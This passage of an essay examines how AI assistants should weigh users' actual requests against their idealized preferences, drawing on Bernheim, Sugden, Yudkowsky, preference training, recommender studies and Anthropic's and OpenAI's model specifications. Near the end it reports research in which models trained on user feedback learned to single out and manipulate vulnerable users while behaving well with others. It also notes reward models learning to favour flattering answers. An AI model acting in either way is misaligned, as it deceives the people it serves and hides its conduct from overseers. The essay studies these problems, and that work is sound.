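Rizzo and Whitman set aside philosophical objections to paternalism, and they grant that policymakers with the necessary knowledge could make people better off by their own standards. So their argument doesn't support giving a person's own say authority apart from its accuracy. It is also weaker against an assistant that talks to one person every day than against a legislature that makes one rule for millions, though even a very attentive assistant would find it hard to predict how that person would respond to an intervention it had never tried. Their dispute with Cass Sunstein in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* is also about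 how much policymakers can know. Sunstein thinks that behavioural policy can overcome such problems, or plausibly could.

Yudkowsky's rule that Fred's informed disagreement settles the matter between friends sounds more like a defence of Fred's authority, but his reasons for it are that people predict badly and tend to meddle. He also says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests, which is a reason to distrust the politician. None of these worries would apply to an infallible and disinterested source. Yudkowsky accepts something like this for genies, since he sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and granting a wish that will kill him. Someone who believes in Fred's authority can agree that the genie should refuse, because refusing Fred's wish is not the same as imposing a different one on him.

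### Bernheim's two reasons for deference

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to people's judgements about their own lives. The first, from classical liberalism, is that a person's views about her life are paramount because it is her life. The second is that nobody else can observe her experiences, so other people can only make educated guesses about how she feels. The first reason would still apply even if others could be certain how she feels.

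Bernheim sets a choice aside if the person misunderstood her options, given the information she had, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. For example, an American visitor to London looks left and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. Bernheim would pull him back and expects the man would thank him. Pulling him back doesn't override his authority, because he chose only to cross the road, not to be hit by a bus.

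Bernheim applies his demand for strong proof of a mistake to a study in which shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. The researchers treated the purchases made without tax on the label as mistakes. Bernheim objects that their own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax, so seeing it on the label may have changed how they weighed the cost rather than corrected an error.

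A person's authority over her own choices may affect how much evidence of a mistake is needed to overrule her. Criminal courts demand strong evidence partly because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Similarly, someone might demand strong evidence of a mistake because wrongly overruling a person is worse than failing to help her. But a burden of proof is a way of dealing with uncertainty, so even the highest burden would not protect her choice if the mistake were certain.

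Bernheim's liberal reason goes further. As with the well-informed buyer of sugary drinks, he would correct only a woman's misunderstandings about opening a restaurant, not her view of a good life. Even if an ideal-advisor theorist concluded that she would change her mind after years of reflection, his principle would still favour the judgement she has actually made.

### Opportunity instead of corrected preferences

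Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticized the idea of an inner rational agent, thinks economists should not try to satisfy corrected preferences at all. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage* and his later replies to critics, he addresses citizens deciding what they want from markets and governments, rather than a planner deciding what is good for them. He argues that having more opportunities is in each citizen's interest. He compares this with choosing a pension at 30, when a larger pension is better even if the buyer has no idea whether at 80 she will want to pay for care, help her children or leave her money to stray dogs.

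Sugden proposed an opportunity criterion in *The opportunity criterion* (2004) as a way to respect consumers without assuming that their preferences are coherent. He states it formally in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016). An arrangement for trade satisfies the criterion if

1. the trades people choose fit together, so that every purchase has a seller;
2. any other trade that is physically possible would give at least one person a worse deal than one already open to him, meaning the same goods but less money.

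Suppose Ann has money and Ben has ten loaves. They can trade at $1 a loaf, and at that price Ann wants to buy as many as Ben wants to sell. They can't trade three loaves for $2, but Ben has no reason to accept $2 when he can get $3. The arrangement therefore satisfies the criterion. A ban on trade would violate it, because Ann might want the three loaves and Ben might want the $3. Nobody has to find out whether Ann really wants bread, or whether she would still want it if she knew more about nutrition. Sugden proves that competitive markets satisfy the criterion even if people's choices are inconsistent.

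The criterion doesn't refer to preferences, so learning Ann's idealized preferences for certain would not change the result. The pension comparison is less robust, since people want flexibility partly because they can't predict what they will need. If the buyer knew at 30 that she would leave everything to the dogs, a plan that did that might suit her as well as a flexible one.

Sugden's requirement of consent appeals more clearly to a person's own authority. Most people would probably accept that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they might reasonably authorize a regulator to make insurers highlight the important clauses. Sunstein supports fuel-efficiency rules for cars partly because he thinks buyers neglect running costs. Sugden replies that, even if Sunstein is right about the buyers, this cannot justify the rules to them unless they accept that they make this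 mistake.

Sunstein objects that welfare matters most and that voluntary exchange can't be its own justification. Sugden replies that he is only advising citizens about their interests, not claiming that voluntary exchange has ultimate moral value. His reply leaves open what a third party should do when someone would be better off overruled. It also offers little guidance to an assistant that a person has asked to choose for them. If a man says "book me something nice", he has used his opportunity to choose by handing over the decision, and his idealized preferences seem a good guide to what to book.

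### Hard cases

Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if the Sirens' song made him beg for release. If he begs, the crew must disobey one of his two orders. They don't need to estimate his idealized preferences to choose between them, because he foresaw the second order and told them to ignore it. Similarly, a gambler might tell an assistant to block deposits after midnight. Refusing her deposit at two in the morning respects her earlier decision. But if Ulysses' ship caught fire, the crew should untie him, because he had himself tied up in order to survive.

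Sugden admits that he has said relatively little about people who want to restrict their own options, and that he may have been too casual in doubting how common they are. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, he treats a continuing person as the combination of her acting selves at all times, which gives the self that makes plans no special status. However, Ulysses was also acting when he ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast, so this view doesn't show that the crew should ignore the order.

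An advance directive is a harder case than that of Ulysses, who could expect to be glad of the ropes an hour later. Suppose a woman instructs doctors not to treat infections if dementia leaves her unable to recognize her children. Years later she is in that state, but she enjoys music and asks for medicine when she feels ill. She will never return to the point of view from which she signed. If we imagine her with her memory and reasoning restored, we more or less recreate the woman who signed, so idealization tends to favour the directive. She may be unable to revoke a directive she no longer understands, but her present enjoyment is still a reason to treat her. Even if we knew for certain what she would want with her memory restored, we would still have to decide how much that enjoyment should count.

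Bernheim does discount some choices that addicts make. Addictive drugs disrupt a brain mechanism that learns which cues predict rewards, causing it to exaggerate the connection, so he sets aside choices addicts make when those cues are present. He doesn't extend this to impatience in general, and wonders whether economists who do are successful workaholics who want everyone to be like them. A smoker who asks for cigarettes on a calm morning, knowing the risks and with no such cues around, seems to fall outside the exception.

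An assistant might still refuse to buy the smoker cigarettes. Yudkowsky says that he, as a private citizen, need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. The smoker's authority over his own life is mainly a claim against interference, so it would count much more strongly against an assistant that secretly cancelled an order he had placed himself than against one that openly declined to order for him.

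Adaptive preferences raise the question of what people owe each other. Suppose a woman who grew up in poverty and never went to school says she doesn't want to learn to read, but she would want to if she knew what reading was like. Her refusal is a good reason not to force her into a class, but not a good reason to close the class or spend less on schools in her village. Sugden's focus on opportunity is useful here because it counts the options open to her, not what she has learned to want. But his formal criterion takes people's initial possessions as given and doesn't assess how they are distributed, so it can't show that anyone owes her a school.

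Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as an exception to his rule about friends, and calls such exceptions dangerous. Parents may overrule a six-year-old who refuses a vaccination partly because the child knows very little about disease. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because some adults are worse judges of their own interests than a sensible twelve-year-old, and their friends still may not confiscate their phones or send them to bed. Children gain authority over their lives gradually, and may have it over their friendships long before they have it over their medical care.

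### What ideal-advisor theorists can reply

An ideal-advisor theory of a person's good might imply that the woman would be better off without her restaurant, but that doesn't determine whether anyone may stop her from opening it. Doctors who know what is good for a patient still need the patient's consent. A theorist can therefore hold that idealized preferences determine what is good for the woman while accepting that she has full authority to decide what to do.

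Ideal-advisor theorists can also reply that an idealized self may want the actual self's decisions respected. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this. If people would not, on reflection, want their extrapolated wishes carried out, the system should replace itself with something they would want, or shut down. He also suggests that a system people wanted to live under should set a few background rules they could understand instead of optimizing every detail of their lives.

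This reply makes deference depend on what the idealized self values. Suppose that, on reflection, the woman would gain 10 from keeping her job and lose 4 from being overruled. Her idealized self might then want somebody to stop her from leaving. If stopping her would still be wrong, her authority counts for more than the value her idealized self places on it. Similarly, Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, critics to whom Sugden responds, point out that people value a sense of agency. Sugden compares this with health, which a person can also weigh when she chooses between jobs. An infallible account of her idealized preferences would already include the value she places on agency.

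Someone who cares only about how well the person's life goes may accept that conclusion and overrule her. The certainty test does not prove him wrong, but it shows that he can't justify deferring to her in such a case by appealing to the risk of error.

### Authority as a constraint

A designer who accepts that people's requests carry authority could add a bonus to the estimated value of whatever they request. One man asked for a beach hotel, although the system's model predicts that he would prefer a walking tour on reflection. The system might add $400 to the hotel's estimated value. The table compares this bonus with treating his request as a constraint, which rules out booking the tour without his agreement. It uses the same figures as before, with typical gaps of $300 between actual and idealized preferences.

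| Model's typical error | Estimated advantage of the hotel | Estimate alone | With the $400 bonus | Request as a constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −$600 | Tour | Tour | Hotel |
| $200 | −$310 | Tour | Hotel | Hotel |
| $500 | +$110 | Hotel | Hotel | Hotel |

With the bonus, a sufficiently accurate prediction can still outweigh his decision, and a larger bonus would only raise the accuracy required. The constraint gives the same result in every row, because his claim to choose his own holiday doesn't depend on how well the system can predict him.

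The system also should not account for his authority by giving his request more weight as evidence. That would make it too confident that he will enjoy the beach, and it might not warn him that he will probably be bored. If it treats his authority as a constraint on its actions instead, it can leave its estimate unchanged, tell him about his last two holidays, suggest the tour, and book the hotel if he still wants it. It can also use his idealized preferences for whatever he has left open, such as which hotel to choose.

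The constraint does not have to be absolute. Ulysses' crew may refuse his later order, and Bernheim may grab a pedestrian before asking what he wants. A system has to judge whether someone has made a decision or just a passing remark, whether he understands the main facts, whether he is able to decide, and whether he has told the system in advance to ignore this kind of request. When it is unsure, asking him will often help. But this is uncertainty about what he has decided and whether the decision is his to make. If he asks the system to read his wife's private messages, its uncertainty about what he would want on reflection does not give him authority over them.

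## How current AI systems combine requests, behaviour and reflection

Chatbots learn what people want partly from human ratings and partly from rules their developers write. The ratings record which of two answers someone preferred when comparing them. The rules also refer to what users would want on reflection. Neither contains an explicit weight like the one in the holiday calculation, so the balance between actual and idealized preferences depends on how developers collect the ratings and how the chatbot interprets the rules.

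### Training on comparisons

In preference training, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. The standard method treats raters' errors as random, so more ratings should average them out.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a more accurate one. With β at 1, the noisy-choice formula scores the flattering answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the accurate one. If most of these raters would have preferred the accurate answer after checking the facts, the reward model has learned their mistake, and more ratings would not correct it. Training can also exaggerate the mistake. A chatbot that maximized the score would give the flattering answer every time, even though 40% of raters chose the other one. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a chatbot,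 which weakens the effect.

Preference training therefore gives idealized preferences no separate weight. They affect the result only if developers have raters judge more carefully, for example by giving them more time or telling them to check the facts.

The ratings may also come from people whose values differ from the user's. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) points out that developers typically combine many people's ratings into one reward model, which makes implicit trade-offs between their values and can suppress minority views. A user with unusual tastes may then get answers that fit neither what she wants now nor what she would want on reflection.

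### Clicks and stated preferences

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, provide better evidence of how much different kinds of preference differ. Many rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, and so rely on revealed preferences. Researchers can compare the results with what users say they want.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in early 2023 about tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them and tweets that a newest-first feed would have shown them. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. The users did not prefer the political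 tweets that the algorithm had chosen.

The researchers also tried ranking the tweets by what each user said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but risked reinforcing echo chambers. These stated preferences are still actual preferences, not idealized ones. A woman may ask for fewer posts from her political opponents, but after some thought she might prefer to know what they believe.

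Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) got closer to idealized preferences in *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off*. In an experiment with 6,488 people, they compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on the preferences people would ideally like to have. People clicked somewhat less often on the second kind, but were more likely to feel better off and to think their time well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. These are self-reports, and people may praise recommendations that suit their self-image. Still, a company that looked only at clicks would have chosen the version that users valued less.

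*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this can happen even if a company has good intentions. It models a user whose impulses conflict with her considered preferences, and a company that wants only to make her happy but can observe only her engagement with its platform.

Suppose a woman opens an app to read her friends' news, which is worth 10 to her. She then wants to close it, but after each post there is a probability p that she gives in to the urge to look at another. Each extra post wastes time worth 1 to her, and on average she looks at p/(1 − p) of them.

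| Chance of looking at another post (p) | Extra posts | Value of the visit to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 | +9 |
| 0.90 | 9 | +1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 | −1.5 |

If a platform keeps making its posts more tempting, a user's visits will get longer until she deletes the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement likewise rises steadily before the user suddenly quits. She will also stay longer if the platform instead shows her more of her friends' news that is worth reading, but then she will be better off. The platform therefore can't tell from the length of her visits whether it is helping her. Her decision to delete the app is better evidence because she can make it when no post is tempting her, but the platform gets that evidence only after it has lost her.

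*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies and markets can worsen the loss of information. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender system, then a count of daily active users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Chatbot developers could make the same mistake by training for time spent or immediate approval. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith (the philosopher who imagined "galaxy Joe"), describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave. Askell and Carlsmith explicitly reject the engagement model. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it is good for them rather than out of compulsion.

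The constitution lists five things Claude should attend to when it helps someone. Suppose a user asks it to fix a bug in her code. Her immediate desire is to get rid of that bug. Her final goal is probably a program that works, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. She also has background preferences she might not think to state, such as keeping the program in the same language. Respecting her autonomy means that if she wants a fix Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to do it her way. If she mentions that her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude should also consider her wellbeing and decide whether to mention the stress.

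Askell and Carlsmith use idealized preferences as an explicit test for when people should rely on Claude, accepting the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can provide it. But if he has said that he wants to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account. In that case, the evidence for his idealized preference is another preference he has stated, which is much safer than a guess about what he would want after years of thought.

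They also warn Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But they count unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault, so asking is not always the safe choice.

The constitution gives no weights for these five considerations, which Claude should balance "appropriately". Askell and Carlsmith say their advice is meant to inform Claude's overall judgement, not replace it. They usually prefer judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, though they admit judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. The holiday calculation partly supports this preference, since no fixed discount was right for both a usual coffee and a mortgage. But a user who thinks Claude gave too much weight to her wellbeing and too little to her request can't point to a number it got wrong.

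In places, autonomy appears to be more than one consideration among five. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. Claude would therefore warn the woman who wants to leave her job and open a restaurant, and then presumably help with her business plan. It is less clear what Claude should do if it becomes almost certain that she will regret the move. Askell and Carlsmith also list autonomy among the values Claude has to weigh against others, including individual wellbeing, and a sufficiently confident prediction of regret could in principle make wellbeing outweigh autonomy.

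### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Model Spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

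According to the new Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

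This comes close to treating a person's authority as a constraint. An assistant that follows this rule should book the beach hotel for the man who has gone to bed, though it could choose a room he can cancel. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the Spec, says the guidance on side effects favours reversible actions, balanced against doing the task quickly and well.

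OpenAI relies more on an order of authority than Anthropic does. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. A default is the model's best guess about what to do when nobody has stated a preference, so a request overrides it. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help without asking the user to justify the idea.

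Much still depends on judgement, because the model should raise the possibility of regret only "when appropriate". OpenAI gives it lists of considerations for grey areas, and examples of good and bad answers. Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples several considerations settle the answer, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of these easier examples, since waiting does little harm and most people have regretted sending something in anger. It is less useful for deciding how to respond to a user who calmly asks for a resignation letter that the model predicts she will regret in five years.

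Neither company specifies an idealization procedure. An hour of reflection may be enough to find out whether someone still wants to send an email. But a lonely man might endorse talking to a chatbot every evening after thinking about it for a week, and reject it after a year. The phrase "on reflection" does not specify which judgment counts. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so only tests can show whether the models follow the weighting the developers describe in these documents.

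### Asking people to reflect

A system can avoid some of the guesswork by helping people reflect and learning from the result. Blair and colleagues built such a system with the language model GPT-3.5. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched simple characters collect apples and rubbish on a grid divided into orchards, each belonging to one character. Their task was to teach the system when the main character was behaving respectfully.

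The procedure had several steps.

1. The system picked a few varied examples of the character's behaviour, and the participant explained whether each was respectful and why.
2. The language model guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant responded, and could go back over the examples if their idea of respect had changed.
4. The system then asked about an example that the model was especially unsure how to classify.
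5. A language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples on the participant's behalf.

The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average. Participants then labeled 50 examples, and the researchers tested the system's predictions on 20 of these that it had not learned from. In a second study, nine people taught the system how a self-driving car should choose between outcomes that would harm different people or animals. The table compares the reflective system with one that had no reflective dialogue and with small neural networks that learned only from labels. For the study of respect, the figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour.

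| Method | Examples from each person | Respect | Self-driving car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Separate neural network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 30 | 48% | 77% |

Reflection seems to have helped in both studies, although the second was very small and its 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 4 to 27 percentage points. Combining people's judgements worked poorly when they disagreed. The shared network did no better than guessing about respect, despite having 21 times as many examples as each individual network. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. They agreed more about the car, where a network with enough labels did better than the reflective system.

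These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reflection. The dialogue also gave the language model more information about each person's criteria, and Blair and colleagues report that their method did better even when participants' opinions were fixed. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from people explaining their existing views more clearly, which also improves a system's evidence about actual preferences.

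Predicting people's answers without helping them reflect is an easier task. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model then predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This didn't test whether the model could predict what people would say after learning more or thinking harder, so a model could do very well on the test and still be poor at predicting when someone will change their mind.

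### Preferences with reasons attached

Edelman and colleagues think that a better record of preferences would still leave out too much. A ranking of options shows that a man puts his career before his relationships, but not whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure from his family. It also doesn't show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after her health to be there for her children.

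If the man works late because his father expects it, a conversation with his father might change his preference, while the same conversation would probably make no difference to a man who works late out of ambition. A system that knew the reason could therefore better estimate the gap between what he wants now and what he would want on reflection.

Edelman and colleagues argue that correcting preferences for missing information or addiction doesn't solve the problem, because the corrections bring in judgements from outside the preference model about what is good for people. They also argue that even choosing which questions to ask requires a theory of values. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, for example, a researcher has to know that it might show up in a choice between telling the truth and being kind.

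They are equally critical of the approach behind documents like the Model Spec, which they call "values-as-text". Text can express reasons, but developers then rely on a language model to interpret it without any shared account of what a value is. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent values in a structured way, along with their justifications and the social norms around them. Such a model should separate enduring values from passing tastes and addictions, represent values that people hold collectively, and apply values in new situations. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user means vitality and joy by "health", so it doesn't try to maximize her lifespan.

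*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, goes further and rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that preferences don't capture the content of people's values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. It proposes aligning a system instead with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A doctor's duties similarly depend on such standards, and only partly on what a particular patient wants.

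A shared standard could settle some questions that estimates of idealized preferences leave open. For example, a standard for travel assistants might require them to mention a customer's last two disappointing holidays and then book what he asks for. But people would have to agree on the standard, and they might not, for the same reasons they disagree about paternalism. Thick models of value raise a similar difficulty, since someone has to decide whether a man's devotion to a video game is a value or an addiction. Edelman and colleagues want to leave people free to choose which values to endorse, but a model that limits what can count as a value can still exclude something a person cares about. They acknowledge that the approach remains mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

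### When a prediction shapes the reflection

A system that helps people reflect can also influence what they conclude. At least five of the 21 participants in the study of respect reconsidered their definitions after the system suggested other features. Suppose a question from the system led one of them to decide that a respectful character would collect rubbish before apples. If she later labeled examples by that rule, the system would predict her answers well, partly because it had given her the rule. Its accuracy would be the same whether she had learned something about her own values or just accepted a plausible suggestion.

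This can make a system look much better at predicting reflection than it is. For example, 100 people can't decide between a beach hotel and a walking tour. If they thought about it alone, 50 would choose the tour. An assistant predicts that all of them will choose the tour, and describes the tour's advantages first whenever someone asks for help. As a result, 80 choose it. The assistant's measured accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%, although it has no more information about them.

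If developers tested a model only on people it had influenced, they would underestimate its error variance and therefore give its predictions too much weight.

Training can encourage this kind of influence even if nobody intends it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. A system rewarded for correctly predicting people's considered views would have a similar incentive, because it could raise its score by making those views easier to predict.

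Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and they count selective emphasis as deception if it creates a false impression. They also note that Claude talks to so many people that even small nudges towards its own views could have a large effect on society. These rules would forbid the worst cases, but even an assistant that describes two holidays honestly has to describe one of them first, and the order may affect which one the user chooses.

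Some evidence is harder for a system to influence. Developers can record the system's prediction before a person starts to reflect, and hide the prediction from the person and their helper. A friend or a different system could then discuss the holidays with the person. In the example with 100 people, this test would give the correct figure of 50%, provided the helper didn't also favour the tour. Two chatbots trained on similar data might share a bias, so a second chatbot may not be an independent check.

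Developers can also measure the influence directly by varying the suggestions at random. The system might describe the tour first to half its users and the hotel first to the other half. If the two groups reach similar conclusions, the order probably doesn't matter much. If they don't, developers should add the difference to their estimate of the system's uncertainty, or present the options in a way that people agree is fair. The study of respect could have randomized which features it suggested to each participant.

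What people wanted before they used the system is also useful, but it can't show which later changes were improvements, and evidence from after the decision can help with that. If people who chose the tour enjoy it less than the system predicted, the prediction was wrong, however persuasive the system was. But they may not know how much they would have enjoyed the beach, and a system that also helps them write up their memories of the trip could influence this evidence too.

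A person's satisfaction with his own conclusion is much weaker evidence. Someone who has been manipulated may sincerely endorse the result, like the man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips. A person's endorsement counts for more if he knows what the system predicted and how it tried to help, and still agrees after a few weeks without using it.

These tests can conflict with helping people. An assistant that keeps its prediction secret can't warn the man that he was bored on his last two beach holidays. Developers could run the tests with a small group of volunteers and let the assistant speak openly to everyone else. For some decisions, the assistant could also give the user time to think without commenting on the choice. If it holds an angry email for an hour and then asks whether to send it, its arguments have little influence on the answer, though an hour's delay still favours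 what the user wants when calmer.
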